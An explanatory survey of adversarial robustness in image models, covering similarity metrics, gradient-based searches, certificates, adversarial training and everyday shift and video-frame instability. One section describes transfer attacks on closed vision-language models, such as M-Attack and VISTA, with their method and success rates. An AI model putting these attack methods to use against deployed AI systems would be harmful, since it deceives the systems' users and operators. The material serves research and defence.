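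These metrics learn from people's choices of which of two candidate images is closer to a reference image. *UniSlider* (2026) points out that these choices don't record how much closer it is. To test whether the metrics also track the size of a change, *UniSlider* showed people two edits of the same picture and asked which one had changed it more. DreamSim and a newer metric, TPIPS, agreed best with the answers, ahead of LPIPS. But even a perfect ranking would not determine the score at which two images are similar enough to need the same judgment.

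Whether two images count as similar also depends on which aspect the viewer compares. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026), which introduced the TPIPS metric, collected one million human judgments on 25,000 sets of three images. It criticises earlier metrics for reducing similarity to a single number, since two pictures can match in colour but not in content. TPIPS therefore takes a text prompt that names the aspect to compare.

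In recognition, the aspect that matters is the label, so judging whether two images are similar already requires recognizing them. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance that always matches human labels is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. A distance matches human labels if every image with the same label as an image x is closer to x than any image with a different label. With such a distance for digits, one could keep a single example of each digit and always label new images correctly by giving each the label of its closest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier provides such a distance, which is 0 if two images have the same label and 1 if they don't.

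A robustness test needs only a radius within which the correct label never changes. A small enough pixel distance usually meets that requirement, though it leaves out many harmless changes. A learned similarity metric could cover more of them, but it is itself a deep network, so a tiny perturbation might distort its score too.

Two photographs of the same scene, like the bottle pair, count as similar without a metric. They have the same correct label because they show the same object, even if their pixels differ a lot. This is an advantage because metrics can be unreliable for such pairs. *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025) reports that slight differences in viewing angle or camera settings often cause LPIPS and older metrics to produce scores that don't match human perception. But the scene can change between shots, such as when a traffic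 light turns green. Using the same scene as the criterion also excludes altered copies of a photograph. Because nobody can photograph a scene in every possible way, the criterion is better suited to measuring average robustness than worst-case robustness.

Under the strictest criterion, two images are similar only if people can't tell them apart, so nobody looking at them could justify different labels. This criterion excludes many pairs whose differences are visible but harmless, such as fog or a shift, so it sets only a minimum standard. Testers also have to check with real viewers that the images look the same. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) disputes the common claim that adversarial examples are imperceptible, because attacks that must work reliably against a robust network leave visible traces.

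### The chain from cat to dog

Even this minimum standard is impossible to meet for all images. The argument has four premises.

1. Take a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog, both of the same size. No value in one differs from the matching value in the other by more than 255 levels.
2. Blend the first into the second in 255 equal steps, rounding each value to a whole level. No step changes any value by more than one level.
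3. Nobody can tell an image in this chain from the next one.
4. The recogniser judges the first image "cat" and the last one "dog".

Any recogniser that judges both ends of the chain correctly must, somewhere along it, judge one image "cat" and the next image not "cat", although nobody can tell the two apart.

The first two premises are arithmetic. The third is an assumption about human eyesight that is safe for most photographs. The Euclidean distance between neighbouring images is at most 388/255, or about 1.5, which is a quarter of the distance for the 4-level change above. If someone could still see a step, we could split it into smaller steps that each change only some of the pixels. The fourth premise is the minimum we expect of a recogniser.

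The argument doesn't depend on neural networks and applies equally to a person who has to answer "cat" or "dog" every time. Adding a third label, "neither", would only move the change to a point between "cat" and "neither".

Each image in the series looks the same as the next, but the first looks different from the last. The argument has the same form as the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but removing all of them does.

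However, the chain forces only one change, which could happen at any point along it. The other 254 neighbouring pairs can keep the same judgment, which gives a consistency of 99.6 percent. A good recogniser would switch among the unclear blends in the middle, where people would also hesitate. The two bottle photographs were not blends, so the argument does not justify MobileNetV2's differing judgments of them.

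### Restricting the demand to natural images

One reply is to require the same judgment only around images that occur naturally. The requirement then doesn't cover blends of cats and dogs. If there is a space between the classes with no natural images, the recogniser can switch labels there.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart images of different classes are in four datasets, including SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes. For each training image, they found the closest training image of a different class, using the largest difference between corresponding pixel values as the distance.

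| Dataset | Usual limit in robustness tests | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

In CIFAR-10, the two closest images of different classes are 0.212 apart, which is about 54 of the 255 pixel levels. The usual robustness test allows changes of up to 8 levels. A chain of images between the two, changing by one level at a time, would have about 54 steps, and a recogniser could switch from one class to the other in the middle, about 27 levels from either end.

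Yang and colleagues prove that perfect robust accuracy is possible when classes are far enough apart. Suppose images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, and a classifier gives each image the label of the nearest class. An image that is changed by less than r is still within r of its own class and more than r from every other class, so its label stays correct.

They also trained ordinary networks that came close to this on three of the datasets. On CIFAR-10, one network reached 99.99 percent accuracy under attack. Because these networks were also trained on the test images, the results show only that a robust and accurate network exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that work on new images.

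Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Adding more images could reduce the distance between the closest pair but not increase it. The researchers also had to set aside a few images because three pictures in Restricted ImageNet appear twice, once labeled "cat" and once labeled "dog", and no classifier can match both labels.

Together, the two MNIST studies show a deeper problem. The closest digits of different classes are 0.737 apart, so by the proof a classifier could withstand every perturbation up to about 0.36 without making an error on the dataset. But Tramèr and colleagues turned digits into other digits with changes of at most 0.3. Both results are correct, because the altered digits are not in MNIST. The space between the classes in a dataset may contain images that people can label correctly, and a classifier that treats that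 space as empty will get some of them wrong.

### Allowing "don't know"

The other reply is to let the model decline to answer, as on the line in the previous section. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) defines two outputs as agreeing if they are the same label or if at least one is "don't know". A model is globally robust at distance ε if its outputs agree on any two images within ε of each other. Along the chain, such a model can answer "cat" for a while, then "don't know", then "dog".

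This blocks the conclusion by changing what counts as the same judgment. The output still switches from "cat" to "don't know" between two images that look identical. A model could also meet the definition by always answering "don't know", so the strength of the reply depends on the share of images the model still classifies correctly.

To build such a model, Leino and colleagues calculate how much each score can change per unit of pixel distance. They then give "don't know" a score equal to the highest that any label below the top one could reach within the radius, plus the most that the top label's score could fall. Suppose "bottle" scores 2.10 and "bubble" 2.00, either score can change by at most 0.1 per unit, and the radius is 1. "Don't know" then scores 2.00 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 2.20, which is higher than 2.10, so the model's output is "don't know". If "bubble" scored 1.80, "don't know" would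 score 2.00 and the output would be "bottle".

On CIFAR-10 the Euclidean radius was 36/255, or about 0.14. Two images with conflicting labels must be more than twice that radius apart, about 0.28. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by one level gives a distance of only 0.22, so two neighbours in a chain cannot get conflicting labels.

The guarantee comes with lower accuracy. A standard network of the same design was right on 85.7 percent of test images, but the method could not certify its judgment on any of them. The new network was right on 77.0 percent when it had to answer every time, and both right and certified on 58.4 percent. On the other 41.6 percent, it either answered "don't know" or was wrong.

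### Similar to whom?

Several of these criteria rely on human judgment as a fixed standard. Experiments with adversarial examples suggest that it can shift as well.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, added a stage to each of ten image networks to blur images roughly as the eye does, then made perturbations that fooled all ten at once. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 levels, which people could see, but people still generally gave the original label if they had time to look. In the experiment, 38 people saw each image for only 63 or 71 milliseconds and then chose between two labels, such as cat and dog.

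People made more mistakes on images with a perturbation that pushed the networks toward the wrong label than on clean images. Noise alone might explain that, so Elsayed and colleagues also showed images with the same perturbation upside down, which hardly affected the networks. People made fewer mistakes on these than on the images with the upright perturbation. In another condition, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" and "dog" for an airplane with a perturbation toward "dog". They chose the targeted label more often than chance.

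An overlapping team, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), later removed the time limit. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, they showed people two altered copies of one photograph side by side. In one version of the task, one copy shifted the networks' output toward "cat" and the other shifted it toward "truck". People had to pick the copy that looked more like a cat, even if the photograph showed an omelette. The changes were between 2 and 16 levels, and about 390 people took part in each experiment.

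Even at 2 levels, people's choices leaned the same way as the networks', but the effect, though real, was small. People picked the targeted copy 52 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance, while a network not used to make the perturbations picked it 85.3 percent of the time. People also made few errors when naming what was in a single altered image, even at 16 levels. The perturbations shifted which of two copies people preferred when forced to choose, which is a much smaller effect than changing their judgment of what an image shows.

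Researchers dispute how far people and networks agree on adversarial images. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone found that people could anticipate which label a machine would choose, for images ranging from television static to photographs of objects. Dujmović and colleagues replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that this agreement was weak, varied widely between people and images, and fell to near chance when they controlled for the choice of images and answers. Many of those images looked plainly strange, so the dispute bears only indirectly on subtle perturbations of ordinary photographs.

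Much larger effects on people appear at larger pixel distances. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered images of 150,528 values by Euclidean distances of up to 30, or about 20 levels per value if the change is spread evenly. Random noise of that size does not affect what people see, and perturbations that fool an ordinary network had almost no effect on people either.

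Gaziv and colleagues got a different result when they designed the perturbations with networks trained to withstand small attacks. At a distance of 30 from the original image, people failed to give the original category about 90 percent of the time. When the perturbation aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by chance. They saw each image for 200 milliseconds, but the disruption was about the same at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

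The perturbations can draw parts of another animal into the picture, so it would be misleading to say that these people were simply fooled. In one example from *L-WISE* (2024), a later project that used similar perturbations to make categories easier for people to learn, the outline of an extra antelope appeared in the foreground. A model that kept its original judgment on such an image might be over-invariant.

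Gaziv and colleagues found that disrupting human judgments typically took perturbations about twice as strong as those that disrupted attack-resistant networks to the same degree. These networks were far harder to disrupt than ordinary ones.

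## Almost identical images that deliberate search finds

The study of adversarial examples in deep networks began with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues. They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make the network assign a different label they had chosen. They found such a change for every image they tried on every network in the study.

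Szegedy and colleagues' best-known examples come from AlexNet, the deep network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. They picked photographs at random and altered each one until AlexNet labeled it "ostrich". Over 64 examples, the typical change to a pixel value was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.7 of the 255 levels. They call such changes imperceptible but report no test with viewers. The claim is believable for changes this small, since changes of 2 levels barely swayed people's choices in later experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues.

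They also tested the altered images on other networks. They split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves, trained small networks on each half, and altered the test digits until one network got all of them wrong. The table shows how often two other networks misjudged these altered digits. The size of a perturbation is again the typical change per pixel value.

| Test digits | Error, different layout, same training half | Error, same layout, other training half |
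|---|---|---|
| Altered to fool the first network (size 0.062) | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Same alterations, enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise, size 0.06 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Random noise, size 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

This effect, called transfer, surprised researchers because the second network had never seen any of the first one's training images. With the alterations at their original size, however, transfer between networks trained on different halves of the data was weak (5.9 percent error, against 2.4 percent for noise). It was also uneven, and digits altered to fool the network with the different layout raised the first network's error to only 6.25 percent.

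### How the search works

To train a network, software calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. With the weights fixed, the same method can calculate how the loss would change if each pixel value changed slightly. The resulting list of slopes, one per pixel value, is called the gradient and gives the direction in pixel space that increases the loss for the correct label fastest.

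Suppose an image has only three values, and "bottle" leads "bubble" by 0.10. Raising the first value by one level increases the lead by 0.02, raising the second reduces it by 0.01, and raising the third increases it by 0.005. The most damaging step lowers the first value, raises the second and lowers the third, each by one level. This cuts the lead by 0.035, so after three steps "bottle" is 0.005 behind and the label changes. Raising all three values by three levels would instead have increased the lead by 0.045.

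Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a fast search that takes a single step of this kind. In a deep network the slopes change as the image changes, so most later searches take several smaller steps:

1. Calculate the slope of the loss for every pixel value.
2. Move every value by a small fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
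3. Pull back any value that has moved further than the limit ε from the original, or outside the valid range.
4. Repeat from the new image.

In symbols, x_{t+1} = clip[x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y))], where y is the correct label, ∇L is the gradient of the loss and "clip" is the third step. Researchers call this projected gradient descent, or PGD. The 2013 search instead minimised c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), where r is the perturbation and l is the target label. The first term keeps the change small, the second pulls the judgment toward l, and c sets the balance between them.

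*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) reported that a search can find one barely visible perturbation that changes a network's label on most natural images, so the search doesn't have to be repeated for each image. These perturbations also worked on networks other than the one used to find them.

### Failed searches and certificates

A search that finds no misjudged image within the limit may have missed one. The slopes around an image can be flat or misleading, so a search that follows them can get stuck even when the model misjudges another image within the limit.

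Such false reassurance has been common. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) count 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than first reported. They describe one warning sign, which they call hardness inversion, in which a model appears to do better against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one. A stronger attacker can always copy a weaker one, so this result means the search was incomplete.

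Most researchers now use AutoAttack, which runs four different searches on each image and counts the model as robust on that image only if all four fail. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), AutoAttack's creators re-tested more than 50 defended models and often found that earlier figures were over ten percentage points too high. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that one training method on CIFAR-10 had 51.31 percent robust accuracy under a 50-step PGD search but 42.43 percent under AutoAttack, with each pixel value changed by at most 8 levels.

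Robust accuracy measured by a search is therefore an upper bound. A certificate proves that no perturbation within the limit changes the judgment on a given image, so certificates give a lower bound. One way to obtain them is to bound how much each layer can magnify a change. Szegedy and colleagues calculated such bounds for AlexNet and noted that small bounds would guarantee that no adversarial examples exist, while large ones are inconclusive. Their bounds for the eight layers range from 2.75 to 11, and the product is about 793,000 (leaving out the normalisation steps between layers), which is far too large to rule out adversarial examples. The network with a "don't know" output in the previous section had useful certificates because its training kept these bounds small.

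Randomised smoothing, which *Auto-ART* credits to Cohen and colleagues, does not analyse the network's layers. It adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy, and takes the most common label as the judgment. If the noise has standard deviation σ and at least a share p of the copies get the winning label, no perturbation with a Euclidean size below σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can change the judgment, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, this radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about 1.5 levels. Because p is estimated from a sample of copies, the guarantee holds only with high probability.

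A certificate covers only the perturbations in its definition, and the original label may be wrong for some of them, as with the certified MNIST model in the previous section.

### Training on altered images

The most successful defence is adversarial training. As *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) describes it, software searches for adversarial examples at each step of training and trains the model on those instead of the original images. The aim is to find weights θ that solve

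min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ near x of L(θ; x′, y) ]

The inner maximum is the search for the most damaging image, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on what the search finds.

Adversarial training was first used to reduce error on ordinary images. Szegedy and colleagues mixed adversarial examples into the training of a small MNIST network and got its ordinary test error below 1.2 percent, compared with about 1.3 to 1.6 percent for standard methods. Goodfellow and colleagues also reported lower test error on MNIST. On harder datasets, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, known as clean accuracy.

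Adversarial training is also slow, because every training step contains a search. For ImageNet, *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) used five search steps of 2 levels each, within a limit of 4 levels. A one-step search is faster but can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which the model loses its robustness but stays accurate on clean images. In the CIFAR-10 tests of *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, one-step training gave 61.58 percent robust accuracy with a limit of 4 levels. With a limit of 8, robust accuracy fell to zero, while clean accuracy was still 84.89 percent. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that failed in half of its runs. With a safeguard added, none of the four runs failed, and accuracy under AutoAttack at 8 levels averaged 50.45 percent. This result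 is for a small network, and the highest published figures come from much larger ones.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 of RobustBench's adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The table lists the top entry in each category. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Dataset and limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Best ordinary model, clean accuracy |
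|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels per value | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8 levels per value | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4 levels per value | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

All four use MeanSparse (Amini et al., 2024), which suppresses small variations around the average in the internal features of an adversarially trained network. The leaderboard has no entry newer than 2024, so better models may exist outside it.

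Robust accuracy had risen a lot by that point. In late 2020, RobustBench listed an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78 percent clean accuracy and 0.00 percent robust accuracy. The best defended model at that time reached 65.87 percent robust accuracy, and an influential one from 2018 reached 44.04 percent. On ImageNet, *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* claimed a record of 38.61 percent in 2022, compared with 62.12 percent two years later.

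The leading ImageNet model classifies 78.80 percent of images correctly when they are clean and 62.12 percent under attack, so the search overturns about a fifth of its correct judgments. The share is also about a fifth for the leading CIFAR-10 model at 8 levels. The ImageNet share is approximate because the two accuracies can come from different numbers of images. *EasyRobust* (2025), for example, reports robust accuracy on 5,000 sampled images and clean accuracy on 50,000. The true shares may be higher, since AutoAttack can miss failures.

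Bunzel also compared the clean accuracy of defended models with that of ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design. The defended models were less accurate by 7.6 percentage points on average on CIFAR-10 at 8 levels and by 8.5 points on ImageNet.

### Altered images and closed vision-language models

These results are for classifiers whose weights the searcher can read. The companies behind the largest vision-language models keep the weights secret, so outsiders can't calculate the gradients. An attacker has to alter the image using other models and rely on the same alteration fooling the target model.

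A perturbation that fools one network may not fool another. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) found that perturbations made with vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and compare them, did not cause errors in ResNets, an older design built on sliding filters. Perturbations made with ResNets did not fool vision transformers either. Newer attacks get around this by making perturbations that fool several open models at once.

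Attackers also aim at features instead of labels. The attacker picks a source image and a target image that shows something else, then changes the source until the open models compute similar features for both. If the closed model has learned similar features, it should describe the altered source as though it were the target. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) presents M-Attack, which does this with random crops of the two images, and claims success rates over 90 percent against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

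Later models from the same company resist M-Attack better. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* that it succeeded 40 percent of the time on GPT-6 Astra. They traced part of the attack's weakness to unstable gradients, which can be almost unrelated for two crops that share most of their pixels. Averaging the gradients of several crops at each step, along with other changes, raised the success rate from 40 to 60 percent on GPT-6 Astra, from 40 to 61 percent on GPT-6.1 Sol, and from 85 to 97 percent on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5.

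Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, concentrate the perturbation where it has the most effect. To find those places, their method, VISTA, hides parts of the source image, asks a vision-language model to describe what is left, and records which hidden parts change the description most. One version uses an open model for this step and sends nothing to the closed model before testing on it. The other sends the closed model 121 queries per image. In both versions, the search runs for 300 steps on eight open image encoders. One altered picture of a duck led to descriptions of a rusty metal object half under water.

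They tested 100 pairs of source and target images, changing each pixel value by at most 16 levels. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded. AttackVLM is an early method of this kind, and FOA-Attack extends M-Attack by also matching the features of small patches.

| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini-3.5-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM (one version) | 4% | 1% | 3% |
| M-Attack | 96% | 81% | 9% |
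| FOA-Attack | 92% | 84% | 20% |
| VISTA, no queries to the closed model | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| VISTA, with queries | 97% | 85% | 70% |

The low success rates for AttackVLM suggest that changes of this size don't produce descriptions of the target by accident. Letting a model reason before it answers protected it only a little. VISTA without queries still succeeded 60 percent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking.

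The standard for "success" is loose here, however. An attack succeeds if an automatic score of the similarity between the model's descriptions of the altered image and of the target reaches 0.3 out of 1. People who checked 300 cases agreed with the automatic verdict 93.7 percent of the time, but a stricter measure, based on three keywords for each target, gives a weaker result. With VISTA without queries, GPT-5's description matched at least one keyword in 88 percent of cases and all three in only 19 percent. The score can also undercount wrong judgments, because a description that has changed into something other than the target counts as a failed attack.

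The perturbations are also larger than in the classifier tests. The limit of 16 levels is four times the usual limit for ImageNet, and VISTA typically changes each value by about 8 levels, nearly five times the change in the "ostrich" images. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy call the results visually indistinguishable from the originals, which is doubtful for changes this large, although a person would still see the duck. They acknowledge that their attack is weaker under smaller limits.

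Success rates from different studies are hard to compare. M-Attack succeeded 9 percent of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one study and 85 percent against Claude Sonnet 5.5 in the other, but the set-ups differed, so these figures don't show that the newer model is easier to fool. Given such a wide gap, it is unsafe to infer from one failed attack that a model is robust. VISTA's success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 70 to 19 percent without the step that finds the sensitive regions.

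### Do attackers need invisible changes?

Gilmer and colleagues object that most of this research addresses a threat that hardly exists. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to keep the change invisible, and found no convincing case. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen to avoid automatic detection, since viewers don't mind. A driver who wants to evade traffic cameras can buy a spray that overexposes photographs of the number plate, and a vandal can knock over a stop sign instead of subtly altering it.

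An attacker may not need to alter images, and can instead submit ordinary ones until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Adversarial training makes it easier if it lowers clean accuracy. The leading ImageNet entry on RobustBench is wrong on 21 percent of clean images, so an attacker would need about five random attempts on average. The best ordinary model is wrong on 9 percent, so an attacker would need about eleven.

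Defences against small changes also did little against large ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested the strongest MNIST defence of the time, which was designed for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel value, by altering only the background around each digit. The digits were still readable, but the model got all of them wrong. Drawing a line at a random angle across the image also caused errors, typically after about six attempts.

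Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper and the first two studies of adversarial examples, disagrees with part of this in a separate subsection. He argues that the number of errors matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and that the right balance depends on how often attackers are present. The leaderboard figures give a rough estimate of that balance if a share p of images comes from attackers who stay within the limit, and the best ordinary model always fails on those images. On ImageNet, the ordinary model is then right on 91.0 × (1 − p) percent of all images, and the defended one on 78.8 × (1 − p) + 62.12 × p percent. The defended model is more accurate when p is above about 16 percent. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8 levels, that threshold is about 7 percent.

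Few image systems are likely to receive such a high share of subtly altered pictures, although a lower share could justify the defence where a single error would be very damaging. The newer attacks on vision-language models weaken one practical point in the objection, that a perturbation may not transfer to a system whose workings the attacker can't see. But they don't give the attacker a reason to keep the change invisible, so the objection mostly holds as an argument about security.

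The better defence of this research is that almost identical pairs reveal something about the model even if no attacker uses them. If two images look the same to people but the model labels them differently, its judgment depends on something that people don't use or hardly notice. Gilmer and colleagues accept this kind of motive. They point out that the 2013 work had no security purpose, and Goodfellow adds in a footnote that small perturbations are a useful subject for basic research.

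Some studies have examined what the perturbations contain. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged perturbations from many networks and found shapes that people can recognise, in one case a frog. It doesn't rule out that other parts of the perturbations also matter. According to *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), adversarial training makes a network's perturbations easier for people to interpret, which suggests that the training changes what the network relies on.

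But a pair of images alone doesn't identify the feature responsible, and there are several possible explanations. A model that passes the test also doesn't necessarily see as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) bases this conclusion on ImageNet classifiers adversarially trained with a limit of 4 levels.

The pairs also provide little evidence of how often a judgment will change in ordinary use. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to MNIST digits that people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51 percent correctly. A deliberate perturbation about one-sixteenth that size reduced the network's accuracy to zero. A search finds the most damaging change among a vast number of possible ones, and the differences between ordinary photographs have no particular tendency to match it.

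## Everyday small changes that alter the judgment

Most perturbations that reach an image model come from ordinary events rather than attacks, such as a camera turning slightly, a video advancing by a frame, or a phone compressing a photograph. Because nobody chooses these changes to fool the model, the relevant measure is how often they alter its judgment. Researchers have measured this for several kinds of change.

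### Shifts of one pixel

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, moved each of 1,000 random ImageNet photographs by one pixel and counted how often the predicted label changed. They fixed the shift in advance and did not search for one that would change the label. In one version, they cut a random square out of a photograph, resized it to fit the network, and compared it with a square cut one pixel further along the diagonal. In another, they shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it on a black background, and moved it by one pixel.

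The table shows the share of images whose label changed. Keras and PyTorch are software libraries that each supply their own trained copy of a network.

| Network | Shifted crop | Small picture shifted on black |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% |
| VGG16 (PyTorch) | 6.2% | 18% |
| ResNet50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% |
| ResNet50 (PyTorch) | 6.1% | 20% |
| DenseNet121 (PyTorch) | 6.8% | 19% |

The highest rate of label changes, about 30 percent, applies only to shrunken pictures, while ordinary crops gave 5 to 14 percent. On crops, one copy of ResNet50 changed its label more than twice as often as the other, so a network's design alone doesn't determine how often its label changes.

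The probability of the original top label moved by 3 to 9 percentage points on average, depending on the network and the version of the test. That is a large change for one pixel, and it suggests that near ties do not fully explain the results.

How often the label changed depended heavily on the picture. Photographers tend to centre their subject and fill the frame with it. Nearly all of ImageNet's Tibetan terriers, for example, are centred close-ups of the face. Azulay and Weiss measured how closely each test image resembled its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. The label almost never changed for the most typical images, but it changed nearly 30 percent of the time for the least typical, even with ordinary crops. A model used to monitor a car park, where people and vehicles are small and off to one side, could therefore be much less stable than its average on ImageNet suggests.

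Engineers later designed networks whose output provably cannot change when the picture shifts, but the proofs cover only wrap-around shifts, in which the column of pixels that leaves on the right comes back on the left. When a real camera turns slightly, a column of the scene leaves the picture on one side and a new one enters on the other.

Shifman and Weiss imitated the real case by cutting a 224×224-pixel square from a 256×256 image and moving the square. They used 1,000 images in which the object stays in view wherever the square moves. The table gives the share of images for which at least one allowed shift changed the result. "Closest image" is their stricter test of whether a shifted copy keeps the same closest match among other images.

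| Model | Label, 1 pixel | Label, up to 9 pixels | Closest image, 1 pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 14% | 30% | 54% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 6% | 14% | 34% |
| open-CLIP | 15% | 35% | 43% |
| DINOv2 | 7% | 16% | 38% |
| AFC | 3% | 12% | 10% |

The abstract of their paper reports a significant change for about 40 percent of images in the best models of the time. That figure counts changes in the closest stored image in DINOv2 and open-CLIP, while the labels changed for only about 7 and 15 percent of images, respectively. The closest-image test is severe because a tiny change in the numbers can reorder two stored images that match almost equally well. The 40 percent figure matters for image search, but it overstates how often a classifier would change its answer.

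The AFC network's output is provably unchanged by wrap-around shifts of whole pixels, yet a realistic one-pixel shift changed its label for 3 percent of images. Training on more data did not reliably prevent such changes either. Open-CLIP, trained on two billion captioned images, changed its label about as often as ResNet50, trained only on ImageNet. The comparison is slightly uneven because Shifman and Weiss evaluated open-CLIP by comparing images with labeled neighbours, but used an ordinary classifier for ResNet50.

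They also propose a repair that needs no retraining:

1. Give every square of 140 by 140 pixels in the image a score, using a fixed formula.
2. Choose the square with the highest score, provided that it also beats its eight neighbours.
3. Pass only that square to the model.

The formula can score squares without finding the object. One version multiplies each square's pixels by a fixed list of random weights. After a one-pixel shift, most of the same squares are still in the image with the same scores, so the same square usually scores highest and the model receives exactly the same pixels as before.

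In a 224-pixel image, a 140-pixel square has 85 possible positions in each direction. The image and its eight one-pixel shifts together cover 87 positions in each direction, 83 of which are in all nine versions. If the winning square is equally likely to be at any of these positions, all nine versions contain it with probability (83/87)², or about 91 percent. In the other 9 percent of cases, the model may receive different squares, but it can still give them the same label.

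With the random formula, the share of images that DINOv2 labeled the same under every one-pixel shift rose from 93.5 to 98.7 percent, while its accuracy fell from 84.1 to 82.7 percent. The accuracy of ConvNeXt-T, a small network, fell more, by 5.0 points with the random formula and 5.4 with another. Some loss is expected because the chosen square covers only 39 percent of the picture.

The protection weakens as shifts grow. With shifts of up to 9 pixels, the repaired DINOv2 still changed its label for about 10 percent of images. The proof also assumes that pixels keep their exact values as they move. This can hold when software shifts an image, but not when a camera turns slightly between two photographs. The photographs would contain different sensor noise, which could change the scores and therefore which square is chosen.

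### Neighbouring video frames

Video provides nearly identical images that nobody has edited. For *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) collected 57,897 images in 3,139 sets from two video collections, ImageNet-Vid and Youtube-BB. Each set contains one randomly chosen frame and up to ten frames on either side, or about a third of a second each way.

An image can change a lot in a third of a second if the camera or the object moves fast. Four trained reviewers therefore compared each pair of frames and removed about 19 percent of them. They rejected a pair if, for example, the background or the blur changed significantly, or a dog's face was visible in only one frame.

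Shankar and colleagues then compared the ordinary accuracy of about 45 models on the chosen frames with a stricter measure, which counts a set of similar frames as correct only if the model is right on every one. This is robust accuracy with the neighbouring frames as the allowed perturbations. The median drop from ordinary to robust accuracy was 16 points on ImageNet-Vid and 10 on Youtube-BB. Most individual models lost more than 10 points on Youtube-BB. Those trained only on ImageNet photographs generally lost 13 to 18, and the models with smaller losses had extra training on the videos.

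A 15-point drop in accuracy means that in at least 15 percent of the sets, the model was right about the chosen frame and wrong about another that looks nearly the same. The accuracy of the best model on both collections, a ResNet-152 with extra training, fell from 84.8 to 70.2 percent on ImageNet-Vid and from 92.9 to 84.7 percent on Youtube-BB. Models that were more accurate on the chosen frames were also more accurate on the worst ones, but a gap remained.

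Because people reviewed the frames, real differences between them are unlikely to explain most of the drop. Without the review, the drop would have been less than two points larger. Programs that also locate objects made the same kind of error. One recognised a fox in one frame but labeled it a sheep in a nearby one.

*Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* (2019), another study of Youtube-BB, found much smaller drops in accuracy. According to Shankar and colleagues, its best classifiers lost only about 3 percent accuracy on frames up to 0.3 seconds away. Most of the difference arises because the 3 percent is an average over frames, while the larger drops come from the worst of about 20 frames.

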